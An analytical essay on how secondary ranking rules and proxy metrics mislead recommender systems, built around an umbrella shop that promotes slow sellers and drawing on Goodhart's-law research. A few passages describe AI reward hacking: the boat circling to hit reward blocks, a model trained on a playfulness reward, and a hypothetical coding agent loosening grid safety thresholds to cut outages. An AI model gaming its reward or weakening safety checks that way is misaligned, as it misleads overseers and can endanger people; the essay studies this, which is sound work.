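Suppose the umbrella shop shows recommendations in four places and reserves some of them for products with a slowness of at least 0.5. Only the hat and the sun cream qualify. With one reserved place, the customer sees the hat, assuming the software picks the more relevant of the two. With two, the customer also sees the sun cream, although its relevance is only 0.05, because no other product qualifies. If the hat sells out, the customer sees the sun cream even with one reserved place. Personalize mixes promoted items among the others at random, so the sun cream could appear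 first.

In Personalize, the filter for ordinary recommendations does not apply to promoted items, so a developer who wants a condition to cover both has to write it twice. Otherwise, a shop that hides out-of-stock products from its ordinary recommendations could still promote one.

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, measured how reserved ad slots affect search. For 66 days, they assigned more than five million users of an Android app store to groups that saw between one and six ads above the ordinary search results. With six slots, the store earned 43 percent more per user than with one, but users installed 5 percent fewer apps. Users also searched about 3 percent more often, probably because they had trouble finding the app they wanted. A company that treated searches as a sign of interest would have mistaken this increase for greater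 interest.

The effect depended heavily on whether the advertisements suited the search. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan divided 10,000 common searches into thirds, according to how often users installed the advertised app when there was only one slot. In the top third, every extra slot raised revenue. In the bottom third, extra slots brought in no additional revenue on average, and three or four slots earned significantly less than one, even though the purpose of the slots was to make money. The researchers suggest that weak advertisements drew attention away from the one at the top without attracting enough installations of their own.

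Enough advertisers bid to fill nearly every slot, even when their advertisements were a poor fit. Users in the six-slot group saw an average of 5.88 advertisements per search.

The researchers then built a system that used recent results to choose the number of slots for each search. Over 22 days it earned about as much as always showing five advertisements, and users installed about 3 percent more apps. This is good evidence against a fixed quota. But the system had to choose between one and six slots, so it could never choose none. The firm modelled in *Closing the Loop* sometimes does best by promoting neither of its products, which a reserved share rules out.

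Amazon's search page also has reserved slots that advertisers pay for. The Federal Trade Commission's complaint, as quoted by Vice, includes the buck urine and an executive's example of a Los Angeles Lakers T-shirt appearing in a search for a Seahawks T-shirt. No court has ruled on the complaint yet. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether the trial should begin in late March 2027 as planned.

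### Items pinned to the top

Pinning an item sets its position directly, without using a relevance score. IBM's *Promoting products* explains how a merchant can place chosen products ahead of the recommendations that the software derives from customers' behaviour, and it suggests this for new products and items with high inventory. The merchant enters the product's code and chooses the pages where it should appear. The product then comes first on those pages even if it suits nobody who visits them.

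IBM mainly controls this with a frequency setting. In its example, a merchant promotes a camera across the camera department but does not want it at the top of every page. At 25 percent, the software puts the camera first on a random quarter of the pages. That works when the product is roughly suitable everywhere. If the merchant pinned sun cream across the umbrella department, a lower frequency would make the mistake rarer and harder to find, but just as absurd where it appeared. At 25 percent, somebody who checked three pages would have about a 42 percent chance of missing it.

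Existing rules that would exclude old stock apply to a promoted product only if the merchant ticks a box. A promotion also runs until someone deletes it, unless the merchant sets an end date, so a pin that made sense in June can still be there in October. Even a promotion with an end date can overrun. If it ends on a Monday and the software updates that list on Wednesdays, the product stays up for two more days.

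A pin can also override a system that would otherwise have done well. Deliverect, whose software suggests extras to people ordering food, says it recommends complementary items, so a customer who orders a burger is offered a side or a drink and not another burger. But restaurants can pin products, which then appear ahead of the automatic suggestions whenever they are available. If a restaurant pinned its new burger, the software would presumably suggest it to customers who had just ordered a burger.

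*Rethinking Financial Service Promotion With Hybrid Recommender Systems at PicPay* (Mendonça, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of showing pinned items less often in PicPay, a Brazilian payments app. The app's home screen had a list of 15 suggestions, about four of which were visible without swiping. Promoted items, such as credit cards, always came first. When the researchers shuffled the list for 28,235 users, the first four places drew up to five times as many clicks as the later ones, so the promoted items had been taking up the places most likely to be clicked.

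The researchers then gave each promoted item a 37 percent chance of appearing when a user opened the app. They chose this figure so that a user would have a 90 percent chance of seeing the item within five visits (1 − 0.1^(1/5) ≈ 0.37). Users took up suggestions from the list 3.2 percent more often overall, and the researchers found no significant fall in how often users took up the promoted items. This suggests that many of the earlier appearances had not benefited PicPay.

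### A minimum relevance score

The usual fix is to set a floor, a minimum relevance score that an item needs before the secondary rule can promote it. With a floor of 0.5, sun cream disappears from the umbrella search at every λ, even when somebody enters slowness on the wrong scale. The same floor would keep it out of a reserved slot or a pinned position if the developer applied it there too and was willing to let an ordinary result fill the place.

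But the floor does not control the order of the items that pass it. At λ = 2 the hat scores 1.60, so a customer who searches for an umbrella sees the hat ahead of umbrella B (1.50) and umbrella A (1.12). A hat is a less absurd result than sun cream because it keeps off some rain, so the developer may take longer to notice the problem.

Raising the floor to 0.7 would remove the hat, even on a day when both umbrellas had sold out and the hat was the best item left. A better solution is to keep the floor at 0.5 and λ small. The hat overtakes umbrella B only when λ is above 1.5, so a value of 0.2 is well within the safe range. The developer can also use the floor to choose only which items get a boost, not which ones appear. Sun cream would then stay on the page in last place, with its unboosted score of 0.05.

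Google Cloud's search software has a floor of this kind. A relevance filter takes precedence over any boost, so microwaves that a merchant promotes will not appear in a search for a refrigerator. The relevance filter does not apply when customers browse without searching. The software then checks only that a product belongs to the right category and passes any filters the customer has chosen.

A floor also depends entirely on the relevance score, which is an estimate. Google Cloud notes that a product whose title is only a cryptic model number will score low on any search. An umbrella listed that way would fall below the floor and lose its boost, however well it suited the customer. A score that is too high lets bad items through. The Chinese retailer JD shows search advertisements only if a model rates them fully relevant, the highest of three levels. *AGPO* (2026) still tracks the proportion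 of irrelevant products that the model wrongly places in that level. If the umbrella shop's recommender gave sun cream a relevance of 0.55, perhaps because sun cream and umbrellas both protect people from the weather, the sun cream would pass the floor. It would then come first at any λ above about 0.51, rather than only above 1.25.

The developer also has to decide what happens when no item passes the filter. In Google's retail software, the default is an empty result if the filter blocks every recommendation. Developers can choose to show generic popular products instead, but the filter doesn't apply to those. Deliverect never returns an empty list. If a shop fills an empty list with its slowest sellers, it brings back the problem the filter was meant to fix.

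Floors seem to work commercially. In a second test at PicPay, with 4.4 million users, Mendonça and colleagues showed a promoted item only to users whose predicted chance of taking it up exceeded a floor. Overall take-up rose by another 1.1 percent compared with showing items at random. The credit card floor limited the offer to 21 percent of users but still reached an estimated 88 percent of those who were interested. The personal loan floor limited the offer to 11 percent of users and reached an estimated 55 percent of those interested, so it hid the offer from nearly half of the people who might have wanted it.

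A simulation in *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Adomavicius, 2017) suggests that a profit-seeking shop can benefit from setting a fairly strict floor on predicted ratings. The simulation gave films random profits and re-ranked each user's recommendations by profit, using only films with a predicted rating above the floor. It assumed that users become much less likely to buy as the predicted rating falls. Profit was highest with a floor of about 4.5. With a lower floor, the more profitable films could not make up for the lost purchases. The exact figure means little, because the profits and the buying behaviour were both invented.

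### Measured trade-offs

A business objective often reduces relevance very little while its weight is small. In *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal (2026) re-ranked Amazon products to favour those with a low estimated carbon footprint. They tried 25 settings of λ with three recommenders and three product categories. With two of the recommenders, relevance stayed nearly flat over most of the range while the carbon footprint fell steadily, and then relevance dropped sharply. The umbrella example would suggest this pattern, because a small weight mostly swaps products that suit the customer about equally well, while a large one starts bringing in less suitable products.

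The largest carbon reduction that lowered relevance by at most 5 percent varied widely. In electronics it was 86.3 percent with one recommender and only 7.6 percent with another. The second recommender produced more sharply separated relevance scores, which Vestrum and colleagues think made its rankings easier to disrupt. Home and kitchen products allowed reductions of over 80 percent with all three recommenders, probably because more of them are good substitutes for each other. A λ that works for kettles may therefore be badly wrong for laptops, and the researchers doubt that any single value suits every case.

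The same value of λ can have different effects in different formulas. Vestrum and colleagues multiply relevance by 1 − λ and carbon by λ, so the weight of carbon relative to relevance is λ / (1 − λ). A setting of 0.5 in their system corresponds to 1 in the umbrella shop, and 0.9 corresponds to 9. Recommendations could stay relevant under such large weights partly because the software re-ranked only the 100 products that the recommender had already picked for each user, out of 24,000. Most products as unsuitable as the sun cream would not have been among those 100.

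The trade-off looks similar when relevance is added to a ranking based on predicted purchases. *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) combines the two in one weighted score and varies the weight on relevance. Modest weights made the results much more relevant and reduced engagement very little. A shop that ranks purely by expected sales could probably give relevance more weight without losing much engagement.

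Some researchers prefer to avoid weights altogether. Momma, Garakani and Sun (2019), in *Multi-objective relevance ranking*, complain that developers spend a lot of time adjusting parameters that affect their goals only indirectly. They propose stating the business goals as limits that the ranking must meet. Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Feasible*, tested a version of this at Avito, a Russian classified advertising site. Their software reorders each search's results to raise revenue while keeping relevance, fraud protection and several other measures at or above their level in the existing ranking. In a 14-day test covering about 56 million searches, revenue rose by 2 percent.

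A limit like this is easier to reason about than a weight, because the developer states in advance how much relevance the shop may lose. But a limit on the loss across a whole page is weaker than a minimum relevance for each item. Avito's formula assumes that each place on the page gets 97 percent as much attention as the one above it. With the umbrella shop's products in order of relevance, moving sun cream from last place to first would then lower the page's total relevance by less than 3 percent. Avito's test allowed no such loss and had a separate limit for the top five results, but a shop that allowed a loss of 5 percent per page would permit this move.

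Averages over many customers hide even more. A 5 percent fall in average relevance could mean that everyone's results got slightly worse, or that one customer in twenty got a useless page.

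## Why a proxy such as slow sales picks out the wrong items

A small weight and a minimum relevance score limit how much the shop's rule can change a page, but they don't change which products the rule tries to promote. In October, sun cream is still near the top of that list. The developer took slow sales as a sign that customers had overlooked an item, which seemed reasonable but wrongly picks out sun cream.

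Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms by which a proxy diverges from a goal when somebody optimises the proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, but each puts a different kind of wrong product on the shop's list and needs a different fix.

### Low sales with two causes

Suppose that sales depend on appeal, which is how readily a customer who sees the product buys it, and on exposure, which is how many customers see it. The number sold is the number of views multiplied by the share of viewers who buy. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

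sales = appeal + exposure

Measure all three from the shop's average, and suppose that appeal and exposure are independent and follow bell curves with the same variance.

If an item's sales are 3 units below average, the best estimate is that its appeal and exposure are each 1.5 units below average, because the two vary equally. In general, the expected share of the shortfall that comes from appeal is the variance of appeal divided by the sum of the two variances.

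If one unit stands for a halving, the item sells an eighth as much as a typical product. By the estimate above, it gets about 35 percent of the typical number of views, and its viewers buy it at about 35 percent of the typical rate (0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.125). With typical exposure, it would still sell only about a third as much as a typical product, so a rule meant to find overlooked products also picks out products that few people want.

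Overlooked items with at least average appeal also become rarer as sales fall. If appeal and exposure each have a standard deviation of one unit, such items make up about 24 percent of the items that are 1 unit below average in sales, but only about 1.7 percent of those that are 3 units below.

Slow sales pick out the wrong items through the regressional mechanism. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. The shop uses slow sales to find items that lack exposure, but items also sell slowly when they lack appeal, and that is the noise. It is worse than ordinary noise because the main goal concerns appeal. The harder the shop selects for slow sales, the harder it selects against products that customers want.

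According to Manheim and Garrabrant, no choice of measure avoids this effect, since every inexact proxy has some noise, but the amount varies. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which compares Goodhart's law with limits on measurement in physics, gives a formula: if ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, a share ρ² of any gain in the proxy is genuine and the rest is waste. When the goal and the noise have equal variances, ρ² is one half. Harder selection increases the genuine gain and the waste in the same proportion, so regressional noise makes the rule wasteful but doesn't make it work against its own purpose, although the main goal may still suffer.

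A better proxy would reduce the waste. The shop probably records how often customers view each product, so the developer could divide sales by views and promote items that few people see but that a fair share of viewers buy. This method is least reliable for the items with the fewest views, which most need promotion. If a typical product sells to 2 percent of its viewers, an equally good product with only 10 views has about an 82 percent chance of having sold nothing.

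How well slow sales work as a proxy also depends on the shop. In a huge catalogue where most products are rarely shown, the variance in exposure might be nine times the variance in appeal. An item 3 units below average in sales would then be only 0.3 below average in expected appeal, and the rule would work well. In a small shop where every customer sees everything, exposure does not vary, so the whole shortfall in sales comes from appeal.

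### The slowest sellers of all

Suppose the developer tested the proxy before introducing the rule, on products that sell between 5 and 50 a week, and found that extra exposure helped the slower ones. The rule then promotes products that sell none. A product can sell none for reasons that rarely apply to one that sells five a week. The manufacturer may have discontinued it. Somebody may have listed an umbrella as garden furniture, or typed its price as £1,500 instead of £15. The product may be out of season, like sun cream in October. Exposure won't sell the discontinued product, and it won't sell the others until somebody corrects the listing or summer returns.

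A relationship observed in ordinary conditions may not hold where the proxy takes extreme values, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal mechanism. Sometimes the developer's model was too simple, but the error was too small to notice in the ordinary range. In other cases the process itself changes. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, which changes the relationship between measured speed and damage. A sales count has a similar limit at zero. A discontinued lamp and a good lamp that nobody has seen both have zero sales, so the count cannot be used to tell them apart.

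Unlike regressional noise, the extremal mechanism can make stricter selection worse than looser selection. Suppose the shop has 1,000 products, of which 20 currently cannot sell and the rest sell at least occasionally. If the rule promotes the slowest 200, 10 percent of the promoted products cannot sell. If the developer narrows the rule to the slowest 50, to concentrate on the worst cases, that share rises to 40 percent, and with the slowest 20 it reaches 100 percent.

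*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on mathematical work that separates a weak version of Goodhart's law from a strong one. In the weak version, further optimisation eventually stops helping, while in the strong version it does harm, because the true value falls as the proxy rises. Which version applies depends on how large the proxy's errors get at the extremes. The proxy makes large errors of this sort on the 20 hopeless products, which hold the most extreme positions on the list even though they don't lack exposure at all.

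Maier and colleagues argue that the strong version is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The second claim is less convincing for a shop, where the developer could print the 20 slowest sellers, read the list and find the sun cream in a few minutes. Nobody could make the same check on a system that chooses among far more actions than anyone can list.

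*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, notes that a positive correlation in ordinary data does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal. It recommends testing a proxy under the selection it will guide, and adds that the four mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful. For the shop, a correlation between exposure and sales across the whole catalogue is weak evidence for the proxy. A better test is to give the very slowest sellers extra exposure for a fortnight and count how many sell.

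### When the rule changes what slow sales mean

The rule may work well at first. Products that customers had overlooked get a higher place, sell, and drop off the list of slow sellers, while those that customers had seen and rejected stay on it. After some months the rule has evened out exposure across the catalogue, so the remaining differences in sales come mostly from appeal, and slow sales are a worse sign of neglect than before. In the extreme case, exposure no longer varies, and an item 3 units below average in sales is also 3 units below average in appeal, up from 1.5 when the rule began.

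This is the causal mechanism, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it can operate without any uncertainty or misunderstanding. Building many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind enough to invalidate the original measurements, however accurate they were. The shop's developer could have understood the link between exposure and sales perfectly and still have ended up with a list of unwanted goods. Raising the weight in response to the disappointing results would make matters worse.

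In the app store experiment on advertising slots, users who saw six advertisements searched more, probably out of frustration, so the store's own action made the search count a worse sign of interest.

Someone can also change the proxy without changing what it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters the grades, which doesn't improve the students' learning. In the shop, a manager whose bonus depends on having few slow sellers could delete an old listing and create a new one for the same product. The new listing would have no history of slow sales, but the unsold stock would still be in the warehouse.

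### Suppliers who know the rule

Outside suppliers could also exploit the rule if the shop let them sell through its website and they learned that slow sellers get a better place. A supplier with unsellable phone cases would have a reason to list them in this shop rather than elsewhere, so the rule would attract the goods it handles worst, even though no one had falsified a figure. Another supplier could split one popular kettle into ten listings, each with a tenth of the sales, so that all ten qualify as slow sellers.

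Both cases are adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because someone with different aims exploits the proxy. The split listings resemble the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

John and colleagues describe a better documented case involving rats. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who feared bubonic plague, paid for every dead rat, and later for every tail. A tail had been a reasonable sign of a dead rat, but the payments made it unreliable. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Soon people noticed tailless rats around the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents started farming rats. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

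Competition makes this likely when suppliers can see how the ranking works. The neuroscientist Oliver Braganza argues in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the people competing. That claim seems too broad for cases where competitors don't know about the proxy or can't affect it. For example, nobody competes to sell slowly in a shop that sells only its own stock and keeps the rule private.

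### What happens to everything the proxy leaves out

The four mechanisms explain how a proxy stops tracking a goal, but they explain less about what happens to the other things people care about that the proxy doesn't measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a model of a person who gives instructions to a robot.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each feature the person cares about. The person's true utility *U* rises with each feature, and so does the state's cost *C*. Resources are limited, so only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible. Each feature also has a minimum value. The person cannot describe everything they care about, so they give the robot a proxy that depends on only *J* of the features, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot then changes the world little by little until the proxy is as high as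 possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy. The robot could then raise the proxy by spending those resources on a feature the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

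The proof does not require the robot to have anything against the unmentioned features. They use resources and contribute nothing to the score.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space mean that their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose the sum of revenue and engagement quality as the proxy. If no feature can fall below zero, the best state gives 5 to each feature, for a total of 20. Maximising the proxy instead gives about 7.1 to each of its two features and nothing to the others. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1,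 and true utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

A shop that ranked products purely by how slowly they sell would be in a similar position. A page has limited places, and the score does not depend on relevance, price, quality or variety, so the ranking can sacrifice any of them to put slower sellers on the page. The theorem does not apply exactly, because a shop can only swap one product for another, not trade relevance for slowness in continuous amounts. But the effect is similar, and the slowest seller comes first whatever the customer wanted.

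Slow sales also differ from the proxies in the example because nobody values slow sales for their own sake. They are only correlated with something the shop values. The theorem still holds, because its proof relies on the proxy rising with the features it measures and does not depend on what is truly valuable.

### When maximising a proxy makes things worse

A state with every unmentioned feature at its minimum is not necessarily worse than the starting point, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a second theorem. It depends on a condition called compactness, which roughly means that, for any level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. When this condition holds and some unmentioned feature can fall far enough, maximising an incomplete proxy can push true utility below any level.

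The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem only describes how bad things would get if the minimum were low enough, and in the actual case it might not be. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, yet surely a proxy can lead people astray even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

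Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy misses the best possible state because it pushes all the unmentioned features to their minimum. Under Actual Balance, a stronger condition, maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Developers should worry about Actual Balance, since few shops expect to reach the best possible state.

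Neth's example has two non-negative features, *x* and *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, the limit on resources is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and the proxy is *x* alone. The resources each feature uses double with every extra unit, so true value is highest when *x* and *y* are equal, at about 3.32 each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy pushes *y* to 0, which leaves 2^*x* = 19, so *x* and the true value are both about 4.25.

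Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 when starting from (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 when starting from (2, 2). The possible states, the proxy and the final state are the same in both cases. Minimal Balance also holds in both, but Actual Balance holds only for (3, 3).

The model does not specify the route from start to finish. One possible route from (3, 3) first uses up the spare resources and then starts taking them from *y*:

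| Stage | *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| *y* reduced by a unit | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy helps at first. Even when *x* reaches 4, the true value is no lower than at the start. Nearly all the harm comes from the last quarter of a unit of *x*, over which *y* falls by two units. A developer who watched only the proxy would see a small improvement at the end.

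A similar route from (2, 2) starts at a true value of 4, reaches 6 at (4, 2), and ends at 4.25. Someone who compared only the start and end would conclude that the proxy had worked, even though stopping at (4, 2) would have gained eight times as much.

Neth also defines two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is how much worse the result is than the best possible state, about 2.4 here from either start. If finding and maximising the true value would use up more value than that, using the proxy is still the better choice. Actual proxy loss is how much worse the result is than the starting point. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

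These results describe the eventual outcome of optimisation but don't show how soon problems begin. Neth acknowledges this limitation, which matters for a shop that changes its rules every few months.

### A proxy beside a main goal

The shop ranks items by adding slow sales to a relevance score. Because the ranking includes relevance, nothing forces relevance to its minimum.

Neth's example can show how much this matters. Let *y* be how well the page suits the customer and *x* be how much old stock it promotes. The shop values them equally, but its software maximises *y* + *wx*, where the weight *w* has the same role as λ in the ranking score. At the maximum, one more unit of *x* costs *w* times as much as one more unit of *y*, so 2^*x* = *w* × 2^*y*.

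| Weight *w* | *x* | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Only a weight of 19 or more brings back the result in which the customer gets nothing. Below that, the main goal loses ground gradually, and a shop that started at (3, 3) is no worse off until the weight exceeds 4. (The numbers belong to this example and do not carry over to the umbrella search, where the scales differ.)

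So the theorem describes what a secondary rule would do if it dominated, and describes a moderate one poorly. A secondary rule can dominate because of a scale error, or because every product is equally relevant and only the secondary term separates them.

However, neither relevance nor slowness measures whether the customer trusts the shop or will come back next month, and the theorem still applies to those outcomes if the software optimizes the total score hard enough. The main goal's score may also be a poor guide. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models users who repeatedly choose from a list of recommendations. Most prefer popular items and a minority prefer niche ones, but the system does not know at first which users prefer which. Ranking by predicted engagement can then lose much of the value that users would get from better recommendations.

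The remedy in that model is a little like the slow-seller rule. The system first shows a mixture of popular and niche items, learns from what each user picks, and achieves nearly the best possible value and engagement. Showing a niche item sacrifices little of either because a popular one is next to it. This is the strongest argument for promoting slow sellers, since some are presumably niche products that have not found their buyers. But the model's system stops showing niche items to people who ignore them, whereas the shop's rule keeps promoting sun cream that customers ignore, because its sales stay low.

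Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave every unmentioned feature unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a true gain. They admit that this is much harder when the set of features to protect is large and unknown. The limits on relevance and fraud in the Avito test worked along these lines, but only for things Avito could measure. The second remedy is for the person to keep replacing the proxy with one based on the features that matter most at the time. This can work if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

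Neth replies that the second remedy assumes people can measure every feature and how much each one matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest remedy of using the best proxy available and stopping when things get worse. In his example, stopping at the right moment on the route from (3, 3) leaves a true value of 6.58 instead of 4.25. The developer needs to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell. Customers who are tired of irrelevant products may take months to leave, and when they do, the cause could equally be a competitor's sale.

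### How hard to push

On the routes worked out above for Neth's example, a flawed proxy is useful up to a point. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their baseline is the best a system can do without any information about its environment or its designer's preferences. The system then optimises a proxy, with a penalty for moving away from the baseline behaviour. A setting, also called λ, controls how much weight the proxy gets relative to the penalty.

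They show that some proxy and some setting of λ will beat the baseline, however little information the proxy carries about what the designer wants. The only requirement is that, among baseline behaviours that look equally good, some sometimes turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law because the pressure has to be neither too weak nor too strong. The law does not mean that every proxy helps or tell a designer which setting to use.

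They also prove that, under other conditions, a very capable system causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an impractically large amount of information. The main version of the proof makes the severe assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, and they relax it only in a limited way.

One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping the number of outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A weak agent that changed code at random would be unlikely to get any change accepted. A strong one might loosen the thresholds, which would reduce the number of outages but risk a catastrophic blackout.

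The stakes are much lower in the umbrella shop, because its recommender can only reorder a catalogue and at worst shows the customer a useless page. Moderation helps here, as it does with the grid. At a low weight, the slow-seller rule swaps two umbrellas that suit the customer about equally well.

### What keeps proxies useful

Some businesses that set sales targets survive, so not every proxy fails under pressure. John and colleagues argue that using a proxy creates a pressure for it to diverge from the goal it stands for. Whether it diverges depends on what opposes that pressure.

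The pressure arises when people, organisms or other things under selection gain or lose according to the proxy, and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal. Both conditions held at Lincoln Electric, which paid its typists by the keystroke. Some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. Nobody has to cheat deliberately, because selection can favour whatever scores well.

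John and colleagues call the resulting divergence "proxy failure", which differs from a proxy-rule failure. The umbrella shop doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody gains by making sun cream sell slowly, and it would sell just as slowly in October without the rule. If outside suppliers joined the shop, both conditions would hold.

Several things can keep a proxy close to its goal. Some proxies are hard to fake because the goal produces them, as when an animal's signal depends directly on its health. Others remain informative even when inflated. If every student's grades rise by the same amount, for example, the order of the students does not change. The person using the proxy can also tie less reward to it. A repeated result in economic models is that pay should depend less on a measure the more open it is to distortion, and John and colleagues see this as the reason so many firms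 pay fixed wages. In a ranking, the equivalent is to give the proxy less weight.

The strongest check in their account is selection pressure on whoever sets the proxy. They describe a firm that wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue, while the department judges its staff by the number of telephone calls. Staff can raise that number by keeping calls short, which loses sales. But if revenue falls far enough, the department has a reason to change its measure, and if the whole firm does badly enough, it goes bankrupt, so market pressure passes down through each level. Braganza, interviewed in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), says that combining several proxies almost always helps, especially if they cover different aspects of the goal, although each new measure takes time and money.

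Market selection is better at correcting large losses than absurd results. If one page in ten thousand has sun cream above the umbrellas, the shop's profits will hardly change, so the developer will feel no market pressure to fix it. Walmart.com's odd links may have lasted a year before a reporter called. Market selection can keep a proxy roughly in line with profit and still leave plenty of plainly wrong results, because an ordinary person can recognise a mistake long before it shows up in the accounts.

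Fernández-Dols (2024), replying to John and colleagues, objects to calling proxies failures or successes at all. On this view, most proxies are impossible translations of vague goals into single numbers, and a proxy "succeeds" as long as the people in a social system are willing to keep up the illusion. That is plausible for a goal like good education, which people understand in many ways, but less plausible for clearing a warehouse, where it is clear whether the sun cream has gone.

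### Which failures are Goodhart failures

A proxy-rule failure is an instance of Goodhart's law only if the proxy tracked the rule's purpose in cases of this kind before anyone used it to choose or control anything, and that use then weakened its link to that purpose.

For the sun cream, the answer to the first question is no. Its sales fell every autumn before the rule existed, and the fall was never a sign that customers had overlooked it. If the developer had promoted one slow seller at random, without searching for the slowest or adjusting any weights, it might still have been the sun cream. The failure requires a rule that covers out-of-season goods, but no optimisation of slow sales. The same is true of the Walmart.com links, because packaging was never a guide to what a film was about.

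The racing boat that went in circles is a Goodhart failure. Hitting green blocks was a fair sign of progress for a boat going round the course, but training on that reward produced a boat that hit the blocks without making progress. OpenAI's goblins are probably another example, if the reward measured playfulness reasonably well in ordinary answers before the model was trained on it. The ten kettle listings would also qualify if they filled the top of the umbrella search, because the suppliers split them in response to the rule.

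Under the extremal mechanism, promoting the same product can be a Goodhart failure in one case and not in another. If the shop promotes its slowest 200 products and sun cream is among them, the rule was too broad. It becomes a Goodhart failure if the developer keeps tightening the rule until only hopeless products remain, such as sun cream and discontinued lamps, because the tightening has broken a link between the proxy and the goal that held for the list as a whole.

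Regressional noise is the hardest to classify. Manheim and Garrabrant count it as a form of Goodhart's law because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. But in the appeal-and-exposure calculation, selection brings more slow-selling items to the page without changing how sales relate to appeal across the catalogue. An item 3 units below average in sales has the same expected appeal whether the rule selected it or somebody came across it by chance. It seems better to call this a weak proxy and reserve the term "Goodhart's law" for proxies that get worse.

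Most Goodhart effects in a shop will not be proxy-rule failures, because no single page looks wrong. When the rule runs out of overlooked lamps and starts promoting dull ones, the shop loses money, but customers who search for a lamp still see lamps.

A developer can apply the test by giving extra exposure to two groups of slow sellers, one chosen at random and one that the rule ranks as the very slowest, recording how many in each group start to sell, and repeating the experiment a few months later. If the random group does badly from the start, slow sales were never a good proxy in this shop. If only the very slowest do badly, the proxy fails at the extreme. If both groups do well at first and badly later, the rule or the suppliers have probably changed what slow sales indicate, although a change of season could produce the same pattern.

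The repair depends on whether the mistake is a Goodhart failure. If it is, reducing the pressure on the proxy helps. The developer can give the proxy a smaller weight, loosen its threshold, hide it from suppliers, or set a date on which the rule expires. In the sun cream case, these changes only make the mistake rarer or move it down the page, so the developer has to change which products the rule covers.

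## Rules that reach cases they were not meant for

The sun cream reached the top of the umbrella page because the rule covered it. Nobody had gamed the rule or pushed it too far. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gives a general account of why this happens in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and summarises it in an article from the same year, *Rules and the Rule of Law*.

### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules

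In Schauer's account, a rule, unlike a command, always deals with a class of events, so whoever writes a rule has to generalise. Lawmakers who want only responsible people to drive cannot assess everyone's character, so they set a minimum age of sixteen. This rule is over-inclusive because it stops fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly, although its purpose gives no reason to stop them. It is also under-inclusive because it fails to cover cases its purpose gives a reason to cover, such as reckless adults.

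Schauer's other example is a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed". The rule keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, lets in bears and pigs. The umbrella shop's rule has the same two faults. It promotes sun cream in October and misses the popular kettle that the shop heavily over-ordered.

Most proxy-rule failures happen because a rule covers cases it was not meant for. Such a rule can spoil a result that would have been fine without it, whereas a rule that misses a case leaves the system doing what it would have done anyway. The two faults are harder to separate when something is in short supply, because whatever goes to the wrong person is unavailable to the right one.

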